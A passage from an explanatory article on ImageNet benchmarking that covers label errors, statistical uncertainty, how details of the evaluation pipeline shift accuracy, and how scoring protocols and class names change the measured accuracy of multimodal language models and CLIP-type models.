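| ImageNet-V2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |

Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds because the method ignores errors in photographs the models disagree on. The true figure for ImageNet-V2 seems much higher, since 11.9% of its labels are wrong according to the human relabelling that Guo used.

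The bounds assume that the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both tests, which is doubtful for sketches and for photographs chosen because they are hard. If the models share more mistakes there, the method counts some of them as label errors. The method can also count a correct label as wrong when a picture shows several objects, because ReImageNet accepts any of them while most derived tests accept only one. Anzaku and colleagues could confidently assign a single label to only about half of ImageNet-V2's photographs. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, improved performance on ObjectNet by about 20% to 30% by showing models the isolated object instead of the whole scene, though the test remained hard.

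Volkov and colleagues also conclude that derived tests amplify ImageNet's errors, because *ε*<sub>1</sub> is 1.7 to 5.8 times *ε*<sub>0</sub>. But *ε*<sub>0</sub> is an error rate on corrected labels, so this comparison does not show that the derived tests have more wrong labels than ImageNet.

### Do corrected answers change the rankings?

On ImageNet-Hard, corrections change the ranking of models only slightly. When Guo accepted only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found, about 96% of all pairs among the 103 models stayed in the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93.

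Guo also rescored all of ImageNet-Hard, using two multimodal language models to correct the labels of images that did not come from ImageNet. The best model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 55.5%, partly because the original labels still counted as correct. No model in the top ten moved by more than one place.

The choice of filter affects the ranking more. Taesiri and colleagues selected the images with a CLIP model, which came last of the 103 models and was still 98th after the corrections. In their own tests it scored 1.86%, behind AlexNet's 7.34%, although it is far more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A similar CLIP model that takes larger images scored 2.02%. ImageNet-Hard is therefore a poor test for comparing CLIP with other types of model.

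Corrections can matter more when researchers ask which type of model handles difficult images best. Guo used the models trained on ImageNet's labels to predict how the 22 zero-shot models would score, given their ImageNet accuracy. The zero-shot models averaged 3.7 points below the prediction on the original answers but 2.1 points above it on the corrected ones. This reversal depends on the language models' corrections, though. On the half that people had relabelled, the zero-shot models were still 8.4 points below the prediction after correction, compared with 12.5 before.

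A hard test can be made cleaner, but few photographs remain. Guo started with the 5,735 validation photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that both ReaL and ReImageNet confirm as showing only the labelled class. The 36 models not used in the selection averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 photographs, 44% on the 444 and 79% on the whole validation set. Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail left only 41 confirmed photographs.

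## How much can a score change without the model being better?

A score can change by more than a point when someone runs the same weights through a different evaluation pipeline. One ResNet-50 gained 1.4 points on larger images, and another lost 1.2 points when a different software library shrank the images. Chance usually matters less. Retraining a network from a different random start typically changes its score by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and switching hardware seems to change the number of correctly classified images by only a few.

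### Chance in the choice of photographs

A score depends partly on luck in which photographs make up the test. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* photographs, the typical size of this error is the standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.0013$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.13 points, so about 95% of test sets of the same size would give a score within 0.26 points of the true accuracy. At 76%, roughly the level of PyTorch's older ResNet-50, the 95% margin is 0.37 points.

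Repeating the test never reveals this error, because the photographs stay the same. The error matters when someone uses the score to claim that a model is better at classifying photographs of this kind in general.

Papers sometimes give a much smaller margin. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) divided the validation set into ten parts and computed accuracy on nine parts at a time. The ten results had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. But any two of these subsets share eight ninths of their photographs, which keeps their scores close together. The formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points for the ResNet-50 in that paper.

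### Comparing two models on the same photographs

Suppose model A scores 90.1% and model B scores 89.9%, a gap of 0.2 points, or 100 photographs. If each model had its own sample of 50,000, the standard error of the gap would be √2 × 0.13, or 0.19 points. The gap would then be about the size that chance produces.

Researchers normally run both models on the same photographs, though, and can count how often each is right:

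| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 44,000 | 1,050 |
| A wrong | 950 | 4,000 |

The 48,000 photographs on which both are right or both are wrong give no information about which model is better. Only the other 2,000 do. If the models were equally good, each of those would be like a coin toss, and A's lead would typically be about √2,000, or 45 photographs, in one direction or the other. The actual lead is 100:

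$$z=\frac{1{,}050-950}{\sqrt{1{,}050+950}}\approx 2.2$$

Two equally good models would differ by this much in only about one in 40 comparisons. This calculation, McNemar's test, is more sensitive because it counts only the photographs that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't.

How much more sensitive depends on how similar the models are. The table gives the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

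| Photographs that only one model gets right | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (4%) | 0.18 points |
| 7,500 (15%) | 0.34 points |
| 19,000 (38%) | 0.54 points |

The middle row matches the average disagreement that Mania and colleagues found among the 66 models from the ImageNet-V2 study, and the last row gives the disagreement expected if those models' errors had been unrelated. Leaderboard readers can't do this test because it requires both models' answers to every photograph, and a leaderboard gives only each model's total.

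### Training the same network again

Training involves many random choices, including the initial weights, the order of the training photographs and the way each one is cropped. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing the seed produces a different network from the same recipe.

For *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), the researchers trained a ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds and scored each network at the end of training:

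| Test | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, original labels | 79.72% | 0.10 | 79.50% | 79.98% |
| Validation set, ReaL labels | 85.37% | 0.08 | 85.21% | 85.55% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.99% | 0.23 | 67.39% | 68.69% |

The network that the team used as its main result, from seed 0, scored 79.85%, which is 0.13 points above the average.

If some seeds produced better networks, the same seeds should do well on both sets of photographs. Wightman and colleagues found only a limited correlation between the two scores, and different seeds came first on the two tests. The standard deviations also suggest that most of the variation is luck with individual photographs. ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many photographs, so luck should make its standard deviation √5, or about 2.2, times as large, which is close to the actual ratio of 2.3.

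Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained each of three networks with 50 random seeds. The standard deviations in accuracy were between 0.08 and 0.11 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points. Picard didn't have enough compute to train the networks from scratch, so all 50 runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights, with only the final layer newly initialized. He expected this to understate the variation. However, Wightman and colleagues trained from scratch with a different recipe and got almost the same standard deviation.

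Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely treat a gain of 0.5 points on ImageNet as significant, and sometimes as enough to justify a publication. Two ordinary runs are unlikely to differ by that much. With a standard deviation of 0.10 points, two single runs will usually score within 0.28 points of each other. If each team averages five runs, the averages will usually be within 0.12 points. A half-point gap becomes plausible only if someone picks the best of many seeds, deliberately or through trial and error.

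Scores vary much more between runs before training ends. In *ResNet strikes back*, runs of the same recipe differed by as much as 10 points after 100 of the 300 passes through the training data, and the gap closed mostly in the last 50 passes. Scores from unfinished runs are therefore a poor way to choose between designs.

### Decoding the image file

From here on, the checkpoint stays the same and only the evaluation pipeline changes. The pipeline first turns a JPEG file into pixels. JPEG stores each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, which a decoder has to add up. Some libraries use a faster approximation of this sum, so the same pixel can come out slightly lighter or darker depending on the library.

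*SysNoise*, a benchmark from researchers at SenseTime, Yale and Beihang University, measures what such differences cost. For *SysNoise* (2023), the researchers trained one ResNet-50 with each of three decoders, and a fourth with a decoder chosen at random at each training step. They then tested every network with all three:

| Decoder in training | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
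|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43% | 76.43% | 75.31% |
| OpenCV | 76.51% | 76.51% | 75.37% |
| FFmpeg | 75.73% | 75.66% | 76.32% |
| Random choice | 76.53% | 76.52% | 76.41% |

Each row is a single checkpoint, so the differences within a row come entirely from the decoder. Pillow and OpenCV are practically interchangeable here, while switching from either to FFmpeg lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. The network trained with FFmpeg does best with FFmpeg, so the drop doesn't mean that FFmpeg decodes worse. Networks evidently adapt to pixel details that a person would not notice. Training with a random mix of decoders almost removes the problem.

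Some video hardware also stores colour in a compressed format and converts it back to red, green and blue. Simulating this reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.09 points, but the three versions of Swin, a type of vision transformer, lost about one point each.

### Resizing

Most ImageNet photographs must be shrunk before they reach the network. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies the closest original pixel for each new one. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four closest pixels, and bicubic resizing uses sixteen.

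Libraries also differ in how they apply the same method. Pillow and OpenCV both have a resize setting called "bilinear". When Pillow shrinks a picture, it averages over a wider area so that fine detail blurs smoothly. OpenCV always uses four pixels, however much the picture shrinks, which can leave jagged edges and false patterns.

The *SysNoise* researchers repeated their experiment with resizing methods:

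| Resizing in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 76.51% | 72.17% | 75.35% | 74.07% | 72.09% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84% | 76.45% | 75.27% | 76.68% | 76.44% | 75.25% |
| Random choice | 76.15% | 76.34% | 75.88% | 76.44% | 76.33% | 75.79% |

For the network in the first row, changing from bilinear to bicubic within Pillow makes almost no difference, but switching to OpenCV's bilinear method lowers its accuracy by 1.2 points. The likely reason is smoothing, since that network was trained only on smooth pictures and its accuracy drops most on the jagged ones from nearest-neighbour resizing. The network trained on OpenCV's rougher pictures never loses more than 1.5 points.

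### How much of the photograph to show

The crop fraction is the side of the final square divided by the shorter side of the resized photograph. It is 224/256 (0.875) for PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights and 224/232 (0.966) for the newer ones. The newer setting keeps 75% of a typical photograph instead of 61%.

Wightman and colleagues tested three training recipes at different crop fractions, with ten seeds for each recipe. These are the averages:

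| Crop fraction | Recipe A1 | Recipe A2 | Recipe A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 80.18% | 79.67% | 77.69% |
| 0.90 | 80.22% | 79.73% | 77.86% |
| 0.95 | 80.24% | 79.68% | 78.00% |
| 1.00 | 80.15% | 79.58% | 78.02% |

The choice of fraction hardly affects the A1 and A2 scores. The researchers originally chose 0.95 because it raised the A1 score for seed 0 from 80.14% to 80.38%, a gain of 0.24 points. The average gain over ten seeds was only 0.06 points. A3 gains about 0.3 points, probably because it was trained on smaller images, an effect the next section explains.

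Some checkpoints don't use this kind of centre crop. Hugging Face stores recommended settings with each model. For one EVA-02 checkpoint, these are a centre crop of 448 pixels, while for a related EVA model they are 336 pixels and a mode called "squash", which squeezes the whole photograph into a square. Nothing is cut off, but the objects become narrower. An ordinary centre crop would give the second model differently shaped objects and less of the scene.

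Both EVA models also normalise colours with different constants from PyTorch's ResNet-50. Using the ResNet-50 constants for EVA would make the contrast of its input images about 17% to 23% too high, depending on the colour channel.

### Why larger test images raise the score

Touvron and colleagues noticed that objects appear larger in training images than in test images. In training, the usual procedure selects a random part of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and scales that part to 224 pixels, which often magnifies the object. In testing, the procedure shrinks the whole photograph before cropping it, so the object appears smaller.

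If *σ*² is the share of the area that the training crop covers, then for a square photograph

$$\frac{\text{object size in testing}}{\text{object size in training}}=\sigma\cdot\frac{K_{\text{resize}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

Here *K*<sub>resize</sub> is the side length of the test photograph after resizing and before cropping, usually 256 pixels, and *K*<sub>train</sub> is the side length of the training images, usually 224. Averaged over the random crops, the ratio is about 0.80. Convolutional networks don't automatically recognise an object at every size, so this mismatch lowers accuracy.

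Making the test images 1/0.80, or 1.25, times as large should correct it. That means a crop of 280 pixels, and Touvron and colleagues found the best result very close to this. They tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels without changing any of its weights:

| Test crop, in pixels | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
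| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The score falls again at larger sizes, partly because objects become too big and partly because the final layer receives values in a different range from those it was trained on. Before that layer, a ResNet-50 averages its features over a grid of positions, which is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. Averaging over more positions changes the typical range of the values. Touvron and colleagues corrected this by briefly retraining the last layers at the new size, which raised the score to 79.0% at 384 pixels. But retraining produces a new checkpoint, so this no longer counts as the same model under different test conditions.

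The same formula explains the crop results for recipe A3, which used training images of 160 pixels. Assuming the usual random crops, objects would appear about 13% too large at a crop fraction of 0.875 and almost the right size at 1.0. For networks trained with A1 and A2, objects already appear too small. A larger crop fraction shrinks them further but includes more of the picture, and the two effects roughly cancel. Wightman and colleagues also found that A1 and A2 gained from test images larger than 224 pixels, while A3 did not.

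The same weights classify more photographs correctly when the images are larger. But a 288×288 image has 65% more pixels than a 224×224 one and needs correspondingly more computation. A model tested at 288 pixels therefore has an advantage over one tested at 224 that is unrelated to what either model learned.

### Averaging over several views

A network can also classify several versions of each photograph and average the results. One common choice is ten crops: the centre, the four corners, and a mirror image of each. An object cut off in one crop may be complete in another, so some of the errors cancel out. The AlexNet paper and several other early papers used ten crops, while most recent scores come from a single centre crop.

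Averaging predictions over several versions of each image raises scores modestly. Ten crops raised the score of PNASNet, a larger network than ResNet-50, from 83.7% to 83.9%. Touvron and colleagues also raised their adapted ResNet-50's score from 79.0% to 79.5% by averaging its predictions at 352 and 384 pixels. Ten crops take ten times as much computation as one, so they are rarely worth using outside a contest.

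### Numerical precision

Networks usually store their weights as 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Many people run them with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and some devices support only 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. The *SysNoise* researchers measured both options on 26 models that they had trained with another decoding and resizing library, NVIDIA's DALI. These are the losses for six of the models, in percentage points:

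| Model | Other decoders, average | Other resizing, average (worst) | 16-bit | 8-bit | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.02 | 1.01 (2.05) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.02 | 0.77 | 5.03 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | −0.01 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
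| Swin-Base | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | −0.01 | 0.55 | 3.59 |

Using sixteen-bit numbers makes no practical difference to the score. Using eight-bit integers can lower it by more than a point, though the researchers deliberately left out the extra training that engineers normally use to reduce the drop.

The last column also includes the colour conversion and, for the ResNets, a rounding rule. An early layer of a ResNet roughly halves the width and height of its grid, and the exact result is not a whole number. PyTorch's usual setting rounds it down to 56 positions per side, while some hardware rounds it up to 57. Rounding up adds a row and column at the edge, and it lowered the ResNet-50's score by 1.24 points and the ResNet-18's by 2.40.

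With every change combined, the ResNet-50 scored lower than a ResNet-34 in its original pipeline. The effects aren't additive. Using 8-bit arithmetic alone lowered the ResNet-50's score by 0.06 points, but adding it to other changes lowered the score by a further 1.09. These are worst cases for someone moving a model to unfamiliar hardware, and a researcher who runs a public checkpoint with its recommended settings would avoid most of these losses.

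### Class order and loading errors

A classifier outputs a list of 1,000 scores without class names, so the evaluation code must match each position to a class, usually using a separate file. If the code uses a different class order from the one used in training, nearly every answer counts as wrong and accuracy drops to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

A mix-up between two classes is harder to notice than an error that large, because the two classes account for only 100 photographs, or 0.2 points. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, so code that matches classes by name alone could confuse them.

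Code can also load the right weights into a slightly wrong network. For a study of hard benchmarks that used 103 classifiers, Guo first loaded OpenAI's CLIP models with the wrong activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to its intermediate values. The models still loaded and ran because the wrong formula is similar to the correct one and neither has weights of its own. Guo corrected the setting and reran the models before analysing the results.

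A similar mistake is possible with ResNet-50. PyTorch's version shrinks the image grid at a different layer from the original design, but the weights have the same shapes in both, so weights trained for one would load into the other.

Even with correct settings, results can change after a software update. *PyTorch Image Models* (2026) is the PyPI page for timm, a widely used library of vision models, and includes its release notes. In September 2026, timm's developers changed how some vision transformers encode positions in the image, and warned that this could alter results at low precision. In October, they corrected the resizing of non-square images in evaluation and fixed a fault in a network called GCViT, which had mixed information from different images in the same batch. The notes give no figures for how much any of these changes affected ImageNet scores.

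Splitting the test across several graphics cards can cause a smaller error, because the software often repeats a few photographs so that every card gets the same number. With 32 cards, for example, each would process 1,563 photographs, or 50,016 in total. Counting 16 photographs twice would change the score by less than 0.03 points.

### Trying to match a published score

PyTorch's documentation lists a top-1 accuracy of 80.858% for its newer ResNet-50 weights. In *Pretrained model accuracy for Imagenet different from documentation*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user who had followed the recommended steps got 80.854%, and another user got 80.844%. Their scores differ from the documented one by two and seven photographs, respectively.

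The first user got the same result on every run, and settings that force PyTorch to use repeatable calculations made no difference. Nobody in the thread found the cause, but the user suspected the hardware. This is plausible because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Graphics cards divide long sums among many processors, and different cards may divide them differently. If two classes have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order.

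Newer cards may also use a different number format. NVIDIA says that its Ampere cards, such as the A100, default to TF32, which rounds numbers before multiplying them. The company says this typically causes no loss of accuracy.

The image library is another possible cause. In the *SysNoise* experiment, switching the decoder from Pillow to OpenCV also changed the number of correctly classified photographs by only two.

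Guo saw similar small changes when rerunning four models on 781 validation photographs. Three of the models gave the same answers as before. The fourth, a ResNet-50, changed its answer on three photographs where two classes had been nearly tied. At that rate, about 190 answers would change across the whole validation set, but many would cancel out or replace one wrong answer with another.

Guo compared measured and published scores for 31 models, using each model's recommended image size and resizing method. Each measured score was within half a point of the published one. This makes a serious error in the pipeline unlikely, but half a point is still 250 photographs, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

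### The causes ranked by size

The table lists the effects from largest to smallest. They are for a ResNet-50 unless the table names another model, and the two ranges for chance cover 95% of cases.

| Cause | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong class order | Falls to about 0.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour instead of bilinear resizing | −4.4 points |
| Test images of 288 instead of 224 pixels | +1.4 |
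| Rounding up instead of down in an early layer | −1.2 |
| Bilinear resizing in OpenCV instead of Pillow | −1.2 |
| Decoding with FFmpeg instead of Pillow | −1.1 |
| Averaging over two image sizes | +0.5 |
| A different sample of 50,000 photographs | ±0.4 |
| Crop fraction of 0.95 instead of 0.875 | 0.0 to +0.3 |
| A different random seed | ±0.2 |
| Ten crops instead of one (PNASNet) | +0.2 |
| 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | −0.1 (ViT-Base: −1.1) |
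| Unexplained differences between users' computers | about −0.01 |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.0 |

The direction of a discrepancy can help identify its cause. Unintended mismatches with the training pipeline almost always lower the score, so the resizing method and decoder are the first things to check when a result is a point below the published figure. If a published figure for the same weights is a point higher than expected, it may come from testing on larger images.

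## How are models that answer in words scored on ImageNet?

Multimodal language models write text, so researchers have to convert each answer into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before scoring it. The conversion method can greatly change the result. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) reports 22.8% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about 7 billion weights. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports 76.3% for the same model.

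A language model answers in words instead of scoring every class as an ordinary classifier does. The answer may be a synonym for a class name, the name of an object that has no class, or "I don't know."

### Three ways to turn an answer into a class

One validation photograph is labeled "lens cap", but its most prominent object is the lens, which has no class in ImageNet. Kisel and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens". The scoring protocol determines whether that answer counts as correct.

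The first protocol is free description:

1. The prompt asks for the most specific name of the main object, without listing any classes. It gives examples of the detail required, such as "golden retriever puppy".
2. The model answers "camera lens".
3. A text encoder, which is a network that represents the meaning of words as a list of numbers, converts the answer and all 1,000 class names.
4. The class name closest to the answer becomes the prediction.

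If *v*(*a*) is the encoder's list of numbers for the answer and *v*(*c*) the list for class name *c*, the prediction is

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\,\cos\big(v(a),v(c)\big)$$

The cosine is largest when the two lists point in the same direction. The name closest to "camera lens" could be "lens cap", which is correct, or "reflex camera", which is wrong.

In the multiple-choice protocol, the prompt offers a few options, including the original label, and the model replies with a letter. If the original label is "lens cap" and the other options are "flamingo", "school bus" and "broccoli", a model shown a camera lens will easily pick "lens cap". The choice would be harder if "reflex camera" were an option.

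The third protocol puts all 1,000 class names in the prompt and asks for the one that best describes the main object. The answer must match a listed name exactly, apart from capitalization. "Camera lens" is not on the list, so it counts as wrong even if the model detected the cap. Kisel and colleagues match such answers to the nearest class name, as in free description, so "camera lens" could still count as correct.

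### The same models under different protocols

Kisel and colleagues tested five models on the 31,250 validation photographs of 625 classes. These are the scores on the original labels:

| Model | Free description | Full list | Full list, repaired | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.92% | 75.40% | 76.40% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 63.86% | 66.74% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.00% | 43.40% | 52.66% | 26.8% |
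| InternVL3.5 | 59.23% | 64.14% | 64.31% | 0.9% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.11% | List too long | List too long | |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 by almost three points on free description but trails it by more than 20 on the full list. Answers outside the list explain only part of its low score, because after the repair it still scores nine points lower than on free description. The long list probably also confuses the model. Liu and colleagues found that the names take up more than 10,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes.

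Kisel and colleagues compared language models with other classifiers using each language model's best protocol. This slightly favors the language models because it gives them more than one attempt.

Many answers outside the list are close to a listed name. About 35% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers contained only words from a single class name, as "space bar" would for "keyboard space bar". Another 6% were statements such as "I don't know". A prompt can discourage such statements. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested three models on another set of images, giving them all 1,000 names and telling them to guess if unsure.

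Kisel and colleagues report that the repair produced a correct class for 34% of GPT-4o's outside answers and 44% of LLaVA-OneVision's. Those figures include photographs with no valid class, where any answer counted as correct. Without those photographs, the figures fall to 23% and 40%.

The choice of text encoder affects free description too. Here the models' answers stay the same, and only the matching changes:

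| Model | Sentence-BERT | SigLIP 2 | Qwen3 Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.84% | 70.92% | 70.32% |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.35% | 65.82% | 68.74% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56.57% | 61.98% | 62.00% |
| InternVL3.5 | 53.11% | 58.91% | 59.23% |

These scores use templates, which put a name into several phrases such as "a photo of a lens cap" and average the results. Without templates, Qwen3-VL's score with the Qwen3 encoder falls from 68.74% to 59.28%. Some apparent model errors are therefore errors in matching the model's answer to a class.

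Volkov and colleagues used free description to get their ReImageNet scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.4, 77.0% for Qwen3-VL and 74.9% for Gemma 4. On the original labels, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.4%, but GPT-4o had the full list of names and a different selection of photographs, so the lower score doesn't mean GPT-5.4 is a worse classifier. With free description, GPT-4o scored 70.9%.

### Why multiple-choice scores are so high

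Kisel and colleagues gave the models four options for each of 625 photographs, one per class, and varied how they chose the three wrong ones. They took some at random and some from the names closest in meaning to the label, according to the language model BERT. Others were classes that EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, often confuses with the label. The last row shows the full list, without the repair, on the same photographs:

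| Wrong options | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Three with similar names | 95.9% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| Three that EVA-02 confuses with the label | 90.7% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 79.9% |
| All 999 | 74.7% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 42.6% |

Kisel and colleagues say that the hardest options lower scores by 10 to 15 points, but the drops in their results range from 9 points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. Options with similar names lower scores less, because similar names don't always belong to similar objects. For "lens cap", BERT's closest names were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are hard to confuse with a lens cap in a photograph.

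Random options make the test easy because they rarely include the class that the model would have preferred. Suppose a model ranks the right class *r*th out of 1,000. With *k* options, it chooses correctly if none of the *r* − 1 classes it prefers is among the *k* − 1 wrong ones, which has a probability of about

$$\left(1-\frac{k-1}{999}\right)^{r-1}$$

A model that ranks the right class tenth would always fail under top-1 accuracy, but it would answer correctly 97% of the time when given four options and 80% when given 26.

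Multiple choice also hides wrong labels. In 55 of the 625 photographs, ImageNet's label was wrong but another class was valid. The test with random options offered the wrong label and no valid class. GPT-4o nearly always chose that label, presumably because the other options were even worse, and each of those choices counted as correct.

### Several photographs in one request

Researchers can save time and money by sending a model several photographs per request. Kisel and colleagues tested this with the full list of class names. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored about the same with one, five or ten photographs, but LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one to 27.2% with ten.

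The order of the photographs affects the scores of even the stronger models. Qwen3-VL scored 63.5% with the photographs in random order and 77.0% when all ten in a request came from the same class. GPT-4o rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. The models tended to give every photograph in a same-class request the same answer. On the corrected labels, the gains were only 7.4 and 3.8 points, probably because repeating one answer also matches ImageNet's original label on photographs where that label is wrong. Code that reads the photographs class by class could accidentally inflate a score this way.

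Scores also depend on the form of the answer. When Kisel and colleagues numbered the classes and asked for a number instead of a name, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 points and Qwen3-VL's by 16, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell to 7.7%. A model can evidently recognise an object but fail to find its number in a long list.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Zhang and colleagues concluded that multimodal language models are bad at image classification. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact name of the labelled class. Under this rule, a synonym is wrong, as is "camera lens" for "lens cap", but a long answer that happens to include the right name is correct. The best open model reached 32.3%. GPT-4 reached 60.6% with the class names in its prompt, compared with 74.8% for CLIP.

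Liu and colleagues concluded a few months later that the newest models had caught up with CLIP-type models. They considered letting models describe each image freely, but found that models often named a common object instead of the labelled one, such as "person" instead of "bikini". Some models also couldn't take the full list of classes. So they used multiple choice with 26 options, labelled A to Z, and chose the 25 wrong ones at random. Qwen2-VL scored 97.4% and SigLIP 97.7%.

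When accuracy is close to 100%, a large difference in ability can look small. Qwen2-VL's error rate nearly doubled, from 2.6% to 4.9%, when Liu and colleagues used similar names as wrong options, but they describe the 2.3-point fall in its score as a slight decrease. The later Qwen3-VL still scores about 14 points below SigLIP on Kisel and colleagues' 625 classes when it describes images freely.

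The protocols don't explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies tested mostly different language models. Both found LLaVA-1.5 much less accurate than CLIP, by 52 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and 20 in Liu and colleagues'. The optimistic conclusion is based on results from newer models.

Zhang and colleagues also had evidence that LLaVA-1.5's weakness was real. They avoided the problem of unmatched answers by calculating the probability the model assigned to each class name and choosing the most probable one. This raised its score from 22.8% to 35.3%. Correcting for how probable each name was without the image raised it to 47.6%, still far below CLIP. The method is slow because it requires a calculation for every class name.

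LLaVA-1.5 seems to make these errors because it had not learned to name some of the classes. It uses CLIP to process images, and a simple classifier trained on its internal features reached 77.1%, so those features contained most of the information needed to identify the classes. LLaVA-1.5 itself was right on 82.7% of photographs from classes that its training data mentioned more than 10,000 times, but on only 3.0% from classes mentioned fewer than ten times. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 85.7%.

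### Class names and zero-shot scores

CLIP-type models don't write an answer, but their zero-shot scores also depend on wording. They convert the photograph and each class name into lists of numbers, then choose the class whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Free description is scored by the same rule, with the written answer in place of the photograph. Changing a class name therefore changes the classifier, even with the same model weights.

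ImageNet's original class names come from WordNet, and many are poor descriptions. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) attributes part of the gap between a CLIP model's top-1 accuracy (64.2%) and top-5 accuracy (89.4%) to class names. "Tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant", so "Asian elephant" can score higher on a photograph of a tusker. "Balloon" is too general, and "hot-air balloon" often works better.

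OpenAI wrote its own list of ImageNet class names for CLIP. For example, it changed "nail" to "metal nail" because CLIP associated "nail" with fingernails, but CLIP then labelled some photographs of screws as metal nails. Overall, the list improves accuracy. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports 64.4% with ImageNet's names and 66.6% with OpenAI's, using the same template for both.

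The effect persists in newer models. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested the giant SigLIP 2 with different names and templates:

| Class names | Template | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Name only | 81.08% |
| OpenAI | Name only | 83.48% |
| OpenAI, revised | "a origami …" | 79.94% |
| OpenAI, revised | "itap of a …" ("I took a picture") | 84.53% |
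| OpenAI | Average of seven templates | 85.01% |
| OpenAI, revised | Average of seven templates | 85.03% |

Better names alone raise the score here by 2.4 points, or 1,200 photographs. The revised names add almost nothing to the overall score, although a new name can greatly raise accuracy on a single class. In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP recognised none of the photographs labelled "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, under ImageNet's name, but 98% under OpenAI's name, "common sorrel horse". Renaming one class can also help another. Changing "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 84%, and accuracy on "espresso machine" rose from 50% to 72% although its own name did not change.

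Some of these improvements come from choosing class names to match the test photographs. Kisel and colleagues raised accuracy on "canoe" from 48% to 100% by renaming the class "kayak", because all its validation photographs show kayaks. Although a model tested with such names has not been trained on ImageNet's labels, the person who chose the names has looked at the test photographs.

Choosing templates carries the same risk. Using the template with the best validation score for each class would raise SigLIP 2's accuracy to 89.96%, almost five points above the usual average. For "polecat", the best template was "a origami polecat", which scored 84%, compared with 52% for the next best. The class has no pictures of origami, and only 32% of its labels are right.

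## Why do public leaderboards give one model different scores?

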